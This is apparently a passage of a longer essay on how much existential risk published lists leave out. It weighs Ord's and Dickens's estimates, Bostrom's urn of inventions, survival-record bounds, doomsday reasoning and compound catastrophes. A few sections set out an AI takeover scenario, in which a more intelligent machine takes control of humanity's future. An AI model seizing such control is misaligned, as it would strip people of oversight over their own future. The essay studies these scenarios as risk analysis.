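In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp write that the field is relatively small but has grown considerably, especially over the past ten years, and that philanthropists have given its institutions hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of that money pays for work on risks already on the lists, such as artificial intelligence and pandemics. Funding this work is sensible if those are the largest risks, but it does little to check whether they are.

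The people who compare risks across the whole field also tend to know one another. *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* describes conversations that the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had with people who think broadly about global catastrophic risks. Most of them seemed to be connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Coefficient Giving also has strong ties to it. People who read the same books and go to the same conferences may well overlook the same risks, so a hundred of them may search less thoroughly than a much smaller group with more varied training.

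Some of the search has to happen in private. Ord told EA Global that he did not want an open online forum where people suggested ways to kill everyone with a disease. That seems right, but secrecy makes it harder for specialists in other fields to notice what those already searching have missed. A public list may also leave out a danger that some people already know about. If they publish it later, readers will think it was discovered recently.

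The best defence of the second premise is that existential risk researchers were never the only ones looking. Physicists, geologists and doctors have collectively spent far more time studying dangerous things. But few of them asked whether a hazard could end humanity, so one that could may go unexamined for years. Clever people could have seen the danger of mirror bacteria for well over a decade before a group of specialists examined it properly.

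So the real search looks uneven. It has been long and intense for asteroids, nuclear weapons and disease, and it would be surprising if people had missed another natural hazard as obvious as these. The search may be much closer to the one-unit case for combinations of dangers, or for technologies that only a few laboratories understand.

### Entries that compilers add for completeness

Later entries could also look small because later lists are more thorough. Someone writing the first paper on a subject will probably discuss the dangers that seem most important, while someone writing the definitive book will want to include even hazards that hardly matter, because readers would otherwise wonder why they were missing.

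Suppose a compiler knows of ten risks in 2000, publishes the three largest, and adds the other seven in a second edition in 2010. The later entries are all smaller because the compiler published the largest first. Nobody discovered anything between the editions, so they contain no evidence about risks the compiler had not thought of. A reader who mistook the order of publication for the order of discovery might still conclude that only trivial risks remained to be found.

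Stellar explosions fit this description quite well. Astronomers had known about them for decades when Bostrom rejected them in 2002. Later lists included them because compilers had changed their minds about what belonged on a list.

Not every entry of this kind is tiny. Ord's book has a catch-all for environmental damage other than climate change, which he rates as highly as nuclear war. He explained on Clearer Thinking that when he looked into particular threats, such as running out of resources, he found it very hard to see how they could cause an existential catastrophe. But humanity is putting unprecedented stress on the Earth, and he would not have been shocked if one of these threats turned out to be serious, so he kept a general entry to cover that possibility.

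He found the loss of honeybees easier to dismiss. A study he cites estimated that global crop production would fall by only 3 to 8 per cent even if every pollinator disappeared. A compiler who wanted the longest possible list could still include pollinator loss as a separate entry, but it would be a small risk and not a newly discovered one.

The date when scientists first described a hazard often shows which of the two explanations applies. If they described it long before it reached a list, as they did with exploding stars, the compilers' standards probably explain the delay. If the hazard was also new to scientists, like the danger from mirror bacteria, it is a genuine late discovery and a fairer test of the argument, but hardly anyone has published risk estimates for such hazards.

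## Why newer risks might be larger instead

In the 2020 essay that reproduces Ord's table, Dickens argued that the next risks people recognise could be worse than any on today's lists, because the most recently recognised risks have the highest estimates.

### The rising trend

Dickens divided the risks by age. Natural hazards, which have threatened people throughout history, have the lowest estimates. Risks that emerged in the twentieth century have higher estimates, and technologies that did not exist when he wrote but might arrive within the century have the highest. Ord's figures, added up for each group, rise steeply from the oldest risks to the newest.

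| Group | Entries | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | Asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, stellar explosions | 0.01% |
| Twentieth-century risks | Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 0.3% |
| Future technology | Engineered pandemics, unaligned AI | 13.3% |

The twentieth-century total is about 30 times the natural one, and the total for future technology, 13.3 per cent, is about 44 times the twentieth-century one. The totals cannot keep rising at this pace, because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, which is only seven and a half times 13.3 per cent.

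Dickens thought risk might keep growing with technology until a catastrophe happened, although protective inventions might outpace the dangerous ones. He called this a naive extrapolation and was at most 50 per cent confident in his main argument.

He also pointed out that a risk can be unknown for two reasons. It may already be possible but nobody has thought of it, as was the case with nuclear winter for decades, or it may depend on a technology that nobody has invented. The rising trend is mainly a reason to worry about future inventions.

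### What scientists would have listed in 1930

Ord supports this worry with a thought experiment, which Dickens quotes. Suppose that somebody had asked the scientific establishment of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. Ord thinks the scientists would have missed most of the risks in his book, especially the man-made ones:

- **Nuclear weapons.** Physicists discovered fission only in 1938.
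- **Engineered pandemics.** Biologists first demonstrated genetic engineering in the 1960s.
- **Artificial intelligence.** There were no computers, and scientists did not seriously discuss thinking machines until the 1950s.
- **Global warming.** The idea dates from 1896, but it began to gain support only in the 1960s, and people did not widely recognise the danger until the 1980s.

The scientists would probably have listed disease, and perhaps comets. Natural pandemics and impacts together make up about 1/1,900 of the total risk in Ord's table.

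More careful searching in 1930 would not have helped much, since most of the missing dangers did not exist yet. The scientists would have had to predict inventions. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that predicting them would have been very difficult though not impossible, and that past attempts "didn't do that well".

Today's lists may be less likely to miss a major risk. In the same interview, Wiblin observed that computing, the life sciences and physics each already had an entry, and asked what was left. His co-host Arden Koehler suggested "killer philosophy", which Leslie had more or less listed in 1996. But a scientist in 1930 could also have named physics and biology as possible sources of danger without knowing what either would produce.

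### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have never drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and they cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

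He uses nuclear weapons as an example of this luck. In September 1933 Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make.

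Suppose a nuclear bomb had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have worked it out, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Sooner or later, people would have started destroying cities out of a grudge or a delusion, or to enforce a ransom demand.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at policing individuals and at cooperating with one another. He regards this as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

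His threshold for devastation is lower than the threshold for an existential catastrophe. It is met if 15 per cent of the world's population dies, about 1.2 billion people today, or if world economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could draw a black ball in this sense and still recover.

People might develop a technology that could destroy civilisation without realising the danger. In 1954, the United States tested a new hydrogen bomb in a test called Castle Bravo. Its scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and thought 8 was the upper limit, but the bomb yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Bostrom notes that it was fortunate they made this mistake and not one in the earlier calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

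The urn analogy shows that a very large risk could be found late, but it does not by itself imply that newer risks tend to be larger. If the size of each risk is drawn at random from the same distribution, the chance that the next one is the largest yet is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number already found. After Ord's eight specific entries, that chance is 1 in 9.

For newer risks to be larger, more advanced technologies must also tend to be more dangerous. Bostrom describes his urn of possible inventions as "highly tubular" because some inventions must come before others, but he does not say that later ones are more dangerous. ÓhÉigeartaigh comes closer when he says that further breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible.

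### How one new technology breaks the decline

Suppose there are three risks of sizes 100, 10 and 1, and searchers are more likely to find large risks early. The first, second and third risks found then have average sizes of 91, 18 and 2. This calculation assumes that no new risks arise during the search. Suppose instead that a new technology creates a risk of size 200 after the second find.

Usually the only old risk still unfound is the one of size 1. The average size of the third find is then:

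(200/201) × 200 + (1/201) × 1 ≈ 199

When the remaining old risk is larger, searchers are slightly more likely to find it before the new one. Allowing for every order of discovery, the four finds average 91, 18, 198 and 4. The drop from the first to the second would have led searchers to expect a small third find.

The decline resumes after the third find, and a smaller addition would not have interrupted it. If the new technology had created a risk of size 5, the averages would have been 91, 18, 5 and 2. The example therefore does not show whether real technologies add risks large enough to reverse the trend. Dickens's evidence that they do comes from Ord's estimates, which could be misleading.

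### Whether new risks look large because they are new

Humanity has a long record of surviving natural hazards and hardly any record of surviving advanced technology. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had posed a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each of them, the chance of lasting this long would have been:

0.99^2,000 ≈ 1 in 540 million

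Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) turned this reasoning into a formal limit in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If the extinction rate μ is constant, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). They looked for the rates at which humanity would have had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, and those at which it would have had a one-in-ten chance.

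| Survival record | Annual risk almost certainly below | Annual risk probably below |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

These limits cover all natural hazards together, including any that nobody has discovered.

Bostrom's objection that only survivors can look back on such a record applies here too. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that it usually makes little difference, because the survivors in a very dangerous world would mostly be those that developed science quickly, and their records would be short. In the study's main model, the limits never more than doubled.

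The objection succeeds only if developing science always takes close to 200,000 years, however lucky a species is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so human development could probably have been much faster.

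The limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. The same method puts only weak limits on risks from technology. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so the one-in-ten test rules out only an annual extinction risk above about 1 in 36. A risk of 1 in 36 a year would make extinction within a century 94 per cent likely. The record puts no limit on the risk from a technology that nobody has built.

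New risks could look larger than old ones even if they are not. In a remark that Dickens quotes, Ord said that someone who knew only how big asteroids are and how violently they hit would think them a very plausible way for humanity to go extinct. Humanity's survival for 2,000 centuries lowers that estimate, but there is no similar track record to lower a first impression of a new technology.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that, before we consider its history, a hazard's risk per century is equally likely to be 10, 1, 0.1 or 0.01 per cent, an average of 2.8 per cent. If humanity has survived the hazard for 2,000 centuries, the two highest figures become almost impossible and the average falls to 0.02 per cent. A new technology about which we know equally little has no such record, so its average stays at 2.8 per cent and it looks about 120 times as dangerous.

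Given what people know, the lower estimate for the old hazard and the higher one for the new technology are both correct. But the gap between them comes from the evidence and may not reflect anything about the technology itself. Ord accepted that his highest estimates are strongly linked to a lack of precedent, and said they could also change the most with a little more evidence.

The missing record is a good explanation for the first step in Dickens's trend, from natural hazards to twentieth-century ones, but not for the step from nuclear war to future technology. In the made-up case, 81 years of survival would lower the estimate only from 2.8 to 2.6 per cent, so nuclear weapons and a brand-new technology should look almost equally dangerous. Yet Ord rates the risk from engineered pandemics 33 times as high as the risk from nuclear war.

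Dickens did not find this reply compelling. He thought most of human history was a poor guide to a civilisation with today's technology and global connections, and that there is direct evidence for some of the newer risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy put the odds that it would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the lower odds give a risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year alone, more than four times the researchers' most cautious limit for all natural hazards. However, Kennedy's odds were a guess, and the one in a thousand is only an assumption.

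### Fears that shrank on inspection

Nuclear war also differs from future technology in that scientists have had decades to study how it would harm people. Early fears focused on fallout, which turned out to be unlikely to kill everyone. In a comment on Dickens's essay, Aird suggested that dangers discovered recently, or not yet discovered, may likewise prove less serious than they first appear.

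Ord's estimate for nuclear war went down in this way. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had expected a higher figure before he did the research for his book. He ended up with a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next century and a 2 per cent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential:

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

The strongest evidence for him was that the scientists now working on nuclear winter, who might be expected to hold the most extreme views about it, do not suggest that it would cause human extinction. He also found it hard to see why industrial society would collapse in New Zealand, which could catch fish and is unlikely to be a target.

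Research does not always lower estimates of a risk. Ord had hoped to show that climate change could hardly be an existential risk, but found this harder than he expected. The Castle Bravo nuclear test was more powerful than its designers had calculated. People became less afraid of fallout, but then began to worry about nuclear winter. Aird considered both changes weak evidence about new risks in general.

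Moderate exaggeration would not remove the trend. If Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics were both ten times too high, they would still add up to 1.3 per cent, more than four times the total for the twentieth-century risks. They would have to be at least 44 times too high for the trend to disappear. Fodor's estimates are low enough to make it disappear, and Thorstad looks for overestimates in several areas, including climate and biology, in the series *Exaggerating the risks*.

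Aird argued that if the world went a few decades with advanced AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology without a catastrophe, that would be evidence about how dangerous powerful technologies are in general. He wrote that people could then lower their estimates in 2070 without having been foolish to hold higher ones in 2020.

### Whether AI is a special case

Dickens found only one reply compelling, and it concerns artificial intelligence. People dominate the Earth's resources because of their intelligence, so a sufficiently intelligent machine could probably take control from them. An unknown technology might kill a great many people, but it would not usually change who controls the future. If AI is so dangerous because it could take control, the trend toward larger risks may have peaked with AI, which is already on the lists.

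Ord reasons similarly. He told Wiblin and colleagues that people, unlike blackbirds or orangutans, control their own future because of their unusual mental abilities, including the ability to learn from one another. He put the chance that somebody develops something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50 per cent, and the chance that people then lose control of their future at 20 per cent. Multiplying the two gives his estimate of 1 in 10.

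AI could also make later risks smaller. Dickens thought that a powerful, friendly AI might prevent nearly every other man-made catastrophe, in which case unknown risks would hardly matter. But he admitted that future technology might create dangers that even such an AI could not foresee, and that something nobody has thought of might matter more than who controls the future.

The trend holds without AI, but its last step then depends on a single disputed number, the 3.3 per cent estimate for engineered pandemics. That estimate is eleven times the total for the twentieth-century risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for biological warfare and terrorism is about 0.02 per cent per century. If that figure is right for engineered pandemics, they are a smaller risk than nuclear war, and AI is the only entry that makes future technology look more dangerous than existing technology.

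### Whether precautions will arrive first

Societies may also get better at dealing with existential risks before new ones appear, so a dangerous technology in 2100 could pose less risk than the same technology would today. Dickens thought this reasonable, but warned against using it as an excuse to ignore unknown risks, since worrying about them now may be what leads societies to take precautions.

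Ord's published estimate of the total risk this century is 1 in 6, which assumes that people will respond as the dangers become harder to ignore, perhaps after some near misses. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the total would be about 1 in 3 if people went on mostly ignoring these risks. He also said that he exp
ects this response, and gave it as one reason for not setting his estimate of unforeseen risks higher.

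Bostrom hopes to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Even if people will eventually invent everything possible, it helps to have the protective inventions before the destructive ones. An online response, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, proposes including this effect in Bostrom's urn metaphor by letting some white balls, which stand for beneficial inventions, lighten the color of the balls still inside. Its example is a century of medical progress, which has made a man-made pandemic less of a threat than it would have been. But Bostrom points out that good timing cannot solve the problem if a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon.

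The record of precautions so far is mixed. Astronomers persuaded the American government to pay for an asteroid search within about two decades of the Alvarezes' theory. Ord doubts this will be easy to repeat, because the astronomers were lucky that a comet hit Jupiter and left a mark as big as the Earth, and that two popular asteroid films came out. There is still no known way to deflect an asteroid large enough to threaten human extinction. A treaty has banned biological weapons for decades, but when Ord's book came out, the treaty organisation had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

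### Noticing a risk and making it possible

The claim that risks discovered later are smaller is about the order in which people notice them. Dickens also describes his trend as one of discovery, but his three groups follow the order in which the risks become possible. The table gives both dates for each of Ord's eight specific entries.

| Risk | When people identified it | When it became possible | Ord's estimate |
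|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disease | Known from experience | Before recorded history | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1694 | Before humanity | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Climate change | 1896 | Industrial era | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1940s | From 1945 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1951 | Not yet in 2020 | 1 in 10 |
| Supervolcanoes | Early 1970s | Before humanity | 1 in 10,000 |
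| Engineered pandemics | 1974 | Not yet in 2020 | 1 in 30 |
| Stellar explosions | 1974 | Before humanity | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

There is almost no trend between the size of a risk and when people identified it. Leaving out ties, the risk identified later is the larger one in 14 of 25 pairs, about what chance would produce. Dating machine intelligence to Butler's letter of 1863 instead of Turing's lecture lowers the count to 12.

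Ordering the risks by when they became possible gives a very different result. If they are grouped into three eras (natural hazards, then nuclear war and climate change, then risks that were not yet possible in 2020), there are 20 pairs of risks from different eras, and the later risk is larger in all 20. Ord's estimates therefore give good support to Dickens's claim of a rise between eras, but much less to his statement that recently discovered risks tend to be larger.

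This removes most of the conflict between the two arguments. Among dangers that are already possible, people may well find the large ones first, so the dangers they find later would be smaller. A new technology adds dangers that nobody could have observed before. Stellar explosions are an example of the first kind, a very old danger that was discovered late, and nuclear weapons are an example of the second.

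The arguments still conflict over technologies that people can imagine but not yet build. Dickens thought that searching harder would probably not reveal risks that depend on future technology. Aird replied that people had already identified AI, nanotechnology and much of the danger from biology in this way. If the risk of size 200 in the worked example had been foreseeable from the start, searchers would usually have found it first. The first find would have had an average size of 161, and later finds would again have been smaller on average.

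The amount of warning people get has varied widely. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction only 12 years before the first atomic bomb, while Dickens still classed machines taking control as a future danger about 70 years after Turing said he expected it.

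## How much risk the lists leave out

Researchers cannot examine unlisted risks directly, so they can only estimate their size indirectly. According to the EA Forum's *Unknown existential risk*, most of the ideas that people now laugh off will probably remain laughable, but it would be overconfident to assume that we have already identified every significant danger. Few people would dispute this, but it is difficult to quantify the risk that remains unidentified.

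### Reasons for the catch-all estimates

Ord put the risk from unforeseen human causes at 1 in 30, and Pamlin and Armstrong put "unknown consequences" at 1 in 1,000. They also had different ideas of what might be missing.

Ord bases his case for a high figure on his thought experiment about the scientists of 1930. According to Dickens, Ord's main reason for not going higher was that he expects societies to take more precautions by the time new technologies arrive. His estimate therefore depends partly on a political forecast. Ord's total would double if people mostly ignored the danger, and if the unforeseen risk doubled with it, that risk would be about 1 in 15.

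Pamlin and Armstrong were thinking of many dangers that each seem extremely unlikely. A thousand unknown risks with a one-in-a-million chance each would add up to roughly their 0.1 per cent, and finding and eliminating one of them would hardly change the total. If the missing risk is instead one large surprise of the kind Ord had in mind, finding it could matter a great deal.

Hardly anyone else has published an estimate for unknown risks. Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard surveyed estimates of existential risk in 2018 and found only Pamlin and Armstrong's. Aird, who invites readers to add missing estimates to his database, knew of only one other, Ord's, when he commented on Dickens's essay in 2020.

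Comparing earlier lists with Ord's table gives a rough idea of how much risk they left out. A list from 1930 would have missed nearly all the risk in the table. Leslie's 1996 list missed much less. It had headings for all nine causes that have their own line in Ord's table, and those nine make up 72 per cent of his sum. It also covered nanotechnology and physics experiments, which Ord put under "other". Its clearest gap was permanent dictatorship. But this comparison overstates how complete Leslie's list was, because it cannot count any danger that both he and Ord overlooked.

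### Subtracting known risks from a doomsday total

Because the doomsday argument relies on birth order and not on particular dangers, its supporters have been assessing unknown risks all along, as van der Merwe pointed out in the comments on Dickens's essay. Pablo Stafforini spelled out the consequence:

unlisted risk = total risk − listed risks

A version associated with the astrophysicist Richard Gott provides a total directly. Treat your place in the order of births as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If n people were born before you, the chance that no more than m will be born after you is m/(n + m). Taking n as 60 billion, and assuming about 13 billion births in the next century at roughly today's rate, the chance that humanity ends within the century is:

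13 ÷ (60 + 13) ≈ 18%

Ord's estimates, without the unforeseen entry, add up to about 16 per cent, which leaves 2 percentage points for risks that nobody has listed. But this result depends heavily on what is counted and how. Some demographers put the number of past births at nearly 120 billion, which lowers the total to 10 per cent and makes the unlisted risk negative. Counting years instead of births changes the result even more. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so the same reasoning puts the chance of its ending in the next hundred years at 100 ÷ 200,100, or 0.05 per cent. The argument doesn't establish whether to count births or years.

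Leslie's version avoids this problem by starting from a survey of the dangers. He raised a 5 per cent risk of extinction to 40 per cent, but it would be a mistake to assign all the extra 35 points to unknown causes. If all the causes would end humanity at about the same time, your birth rank is equally good evidence for each of them. Suppose that known dangers made up 4 of the original 5 points and unknown ones made up 1. All of them grow eightfold, to 32 points and 8, so unknown dangers still make up a fifth of the risk. Stafforini himself noted that arguments of this general kind can change the estimates for specific risks as well as the total.

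Many philosophers reject the argument altogether. One common objection is that it takes your existence for granted. In the example with the cubicles, heads fills a hundred of them and tails fills ten. If you might not have been in any cubicle, heads gives you ten times as many chances of being in one, and this exactly cancels the evidence from seeing the number 7:

100 × 1/100 = 10 × 1/10

The probability of tails goes back to 50 per cent. This objection has the odd consequence that your existence alone is strong evidence for an enormous population. Other critics say that nobody can specify who belongs in the sequence. If our descendants gradually become another species, human births will end without any catastrophe. People might also keep having children for a million years under a permanent dictatorship, and a risk total based on births would not include it.

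Dickens found this style of reasoning "pretty suspect", partly because the results depend on an initial assumption about how many people will ever live, and nobody knows how to choose one. Stafforini was puzzled that most published estimates, including Ord's, do not seem to use such arguments. He wanted the estimators to say whether they thought the arguments were wrong or just did not know how to account for them.

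Stafforini also mentioned an argument that bears on particular causes. Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, so something seems to stop lifeless planets from producing civilisations that spread visibly through space. This obstacle is often called the Great Filter. Katja Grace and Greg Lewis have noted that a hostile machine intelligence cannot be the filter, because it would presumably spread through space itself and we would see the machines instead of their makers. Anyone who relies on the Great Filter should therefore move some probability from AI to disasters that leave nothing that would spread through space, possibly including ones nobody has listed. But if the filter is the difficulty of life starting at all, we have already passed it, and the absence of visible civilisations is not evidence about our future.

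### Dangers beyond human understanding

Torres (2016), in *A New Doomsday Argument*, gave a reason to raise the total that doesn't depend on birth order. There may be hazards that humans could never understand, however far science advances. A chipmunk cannot form the concept of an electron, so it cannot know about supernovae or gamma-ray bursts, or even know that it is ignorant of them. Human brains also evolved, so they may have similar limits.

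Torres separated these from hazards that science cannot yet explain. In the early twentieth century nobody had the theory or evidence to connect burning fossil fuels with climate change, and many people welcomed the car as a cure for streets full of horse manure. Similarly, an experiment planned for six years from now might be dangerous for reasons that physicists will not understand for another ten years. Torres concluded that science should advance as quickly as possible. That would help with this experiment, but it would also bring forward other inventions that nobody yet understands.

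Humanity's long survival suggests that natural hazards capable of causing extinction are rare, including any we can't understand. Torres objected that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the record provides no useful information. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that this effect usually makes little difference, and their limit on natural extinction risk applies to every natural hazard, whether or not anyone can understand it. The chipmunk's ignorance of asteroids, for example, does not make them hit more often. Torres's argument has more force for new technology, where there is hardly any record of survival, but it does not indicate how much risk to add.

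### Whether smaller disasters should have come first

In an online discussion of Ord's estimates in 2020, a commenter named Tobias thought they were too high. He argued that it is hard to kill everyone when some people live in remote villages and others are in submarines or on the International Space Station. He also argued that if unforeseen causes had about a 3 per cent chance of ending humanity in a century, they should much more often kill, say, 10 per cent of people, and that has not happened.

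How much this proves depends on how much more common the smaller disasters are. Suppose an unforeseen disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity is r times as likely as one that kills everyone. If the danger has been constant, the chance of a century without a disaster that kills at least a tenth is e^(−0.03r).

| Times as common (r) | Expected per century | Chance of a century with none |
|---|---|---|
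| 1 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 100 | 3 | 5% |
| 250 | 7.5 | 0.06% |

A quiet century is weak evidence against Ord's figure if smaller disasters are ten times as common, and strong evidence if they are a hundred times as common. Tobias noted that researchers usually model deaths in war with a Pareto distribution, in which larger death tolls are steadily rarer. Another commenter argued that a disaster killing 10 per cent of humanity should be less likely than one killing everyone, because only a narrow range of asteroid sizes would kill about a tenth, but withdrew the claim after Aird pointed out that there are far more asteroids in the smaller range. Ord's book puts the chance of an impact per century at 1 in 6,000 for asteroids one to ten kilometres across and 1 in 1.5 million for larger ones, a ratio of 250.

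Richard Ngo had a better reply. He expected small engineered pandemics, but only once effective genetic engineering was widespread, so their absence so far was not much evidence. Aird thought the same applied to most of the unforeseen risks. The calculation above assumes that the danger is constant, so it does not work for risks from technologies that do not exist yet.

Some hazards might also have no common smaller version. Vacuum decay, for example, would not stop after destroying a tenth of the world. The commenter who had withdrawn the point about asteroids argued that an AI with the means and motive to kill 10 per cent of people would probably have the means and motive to kill everyone. Aird was less sure, because AI could also do damage through accidents or misuse, and smaller disasters of that sort might well come first. He thought even nuclear weapons fitted the usual pattern, since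 there was one bomb before there were thousands, and two cities were destroyed before a full-scale nuclear war was possible.

If common smaller versions of a danger lead people to discover it, most of the dangers still unknown will lack such versions. Aird thought the quiet century should still lower people's estimate of how much unknown danger there is, and that they should also expect the remaining dangers to have fewer precedents.

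A made-up example shows how both can be right. Suppose there are two possible unknown dangers, each independently with a 50 per cent chance of existing and, if it exists, a 3 per cent chance per century of ending humanity. The first kills a tenth of humanity a hundred times as often as it kills everyone, while the second has no smaller version. Together they add 3 percentage points to the total risk per century. After a century in which neither has struck, the chance that the first exists falls to about 5 per cent, while the chance that the second exists stays at about 49 per cent. Together they now add only 1.6 points, and nine-tenths of that comes from the second, which would give no warning.

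The dispute was also partly about how to count deaths. Tobias listed some modern causes that had killed large numbers without anybody calling them catastrophes. Smoking kills about a thousandth of the world's population every year, and he put road deaths in the twentieth century at 60 million. New products can therefore kill on a huge scale, but it is hard to see how cigarettes or cars could come to threaten everyone. Ord's 3 per cent includes outcomes short of extinction. A disaster that left only remote villagers alive could still end civilisation for good. Another such outcome is a permanent world dictatorship, and its smaller version, an ordinary dictatorship, has been common.

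### Counting the gaps by comparing lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching another batch. If many of the fish in the second batch are marked, the ecologists have probably already caught a large share of the population. Someone could try this method, called capture–recapture, on lists of risks.

Suppose one compiler names 10 categories, another names 12, and 8 appear on both lists. The second compiler found 8 of the first compiler's 10, or 80 per cent. If that compiler also found 80 per cent of all the categories there are, the 12 on the second list imply a total of:

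10 × 12 ÷ 8 = 15

The two lists together name 10 + 12 − 8 = 14 categories, so only one is missing.

This method works only if the compilers searched independently, and real compilers have read one another's lists. If there are really 30 categories, two independent lists of 10 and 12 would share about 10 × 12 ÷ 30 = 4 entries. If the second compiler replaces four independently found entries with four copied from the first list, the lists share 8. The method then gives a total of 10 × 12 ÷ 8 = 15 categories. The two lists cover 14 between them, so the estimate is that one is missing, when 16 actually are.

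The estimate can be too low even if nobody copies. Perhaps the 8 shared entries are famous dangers that every compiler finds, while the first list has 2 obscure ones and the second has 4 different obscure ones. The famous entries reveal nothing about how well the compilers search for obscure dangers, so it makes sense to set them aside. That leaves lists of 2 and 4 with no overlap, and the formula would divide by zero. A standard correction for small samples adds one to each count:

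(2 + 1) × (4 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1) − 1 = 14 obscure categories

Six of those are already listed, so the estimated number missing rises from one to eight. With such small numbers this is hardly better than a guess, but it shows that the first estimate was unreliable.

Compilers can also change the result by dividing the categories differently. If both compilers split each of the 8 shared entries in two, their lists have 18 and 20 entries and share 16. The estimated total is now 22.5 categories, and they have listed 22, so the estimated number missing is 0.5, even though nobody has discovered a new risk.

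Even a reliable count of the missing categories would not measure the missing risk, because some categories carry far more risk than others. Omitting stellar explosions from Ord's table would leave out a one-in-a-billion risk, while omitting AI would leave out more than half the table's total risk.

### Catastrophes without a single cause

A list might include every important hazard and still leave out much of the danger. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued that researchers had concentrated on hazards and neglected vulnerability and exposure. In disaster studies, an earthquake is a hazard, badly built houses are a vulnerability, and exposure is the number of people living near the fault. In the paper's "boring" apocalypses, weaknesses in a society cause most of the damage, and there may be no spectacular event to put on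 a list.

Cremer and Kemp made a similar criticism in 2021. They wanted researchers to assess how hazards interact with vulnerability, exposure and the way societies respond, because a poor response can do more harm than the original disaster.

Suppose that over ten years a severe drought, a long failure of the power grid and a breakdown in the grain trade each have a 10 per cent chance of happening. Civilisation could survive any two of them but not all three. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. But a drought can reduce hydroelectric power, and governments that are short of both food and electricity may stop exporting grain. If the drought raises the chance of a power failure to 50 per cent, and the two together raise the chance of a trade breakdown to 50 per cent, the result is:

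0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%

That is 25 times as likely, although none of the three would qualify as an existential risk alone. Anyone who went through a list one hazard at a time would miss it, but a broad entry such as Pamlin and Armstrong's "global system collapse" would cover it.

One reply is that omitted items such as fragile societies and termination shock are routes to disaster, not extra causes. Ord thought a full-scale nuclear war would have a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity's potential. That figure should already allow for failed harvests, broken supply chains and bad government afterwards, so a separate entry for fragile societies would count the same catastrophes twice. Termination shock is similar, since another disaster would first have to interrupt the geoengineering that was cooling the planet.

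The reply works when at least one listed hazard is involved and the estimator has allowed for everything that might follow. It does not cover the example of the drought, power failure and grain trade, unless the list has a very broad entry for environmental damage. Even when a listed hazard is involved, the estimator may not have allowed for enough. Someone judging the danger from an eruption may picture it striking a world that is otherwise coping well. The list is then complete, but its numbers are too low, and adding entries would not correct them.

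### Dividing the effort

Money and time can go towards finding unlisted risks, making societies generally more resilient, or reducing the risks already on the lists. Ord's figures allow a rough comparison. A project that cut the risk from AI by a hundredth would reduce the total by 0.1 percentage points. A search for unforeseen dangers would have to lead to a 3 per cent cut in the risk from them to match that. Measures that cut every risk by half a per cent would have about the same effect. On Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate, a search would have to lead to the elimination of all unknown risk to reduce the total by 0.1 points.

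These comparisons favour search only if it takes few resources, and that depends on where the missing risk comes from. Dickens doubted that searching would reveal dangers from future technology, and suggested a fund to address them that would invest its money for decades or centuries and spend it when the danger became high enough. If Aird is right that people can foresee such dangers, researchers should watch new fields closely, as the biologists did with mirror bacteria, and a small group may achieve a lot before anyone has built the dangerous technology.

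The doomsday argument would hardly change how effort is divided among the three kinds of work. If it raises the probability of every cause in the same proportion, all three become more urgent together. Even if few categories are missing, that would not justify ending the search, because researchers might still find an important mechanism inside a familiar category, as Crutzen and Birks did with smoke.

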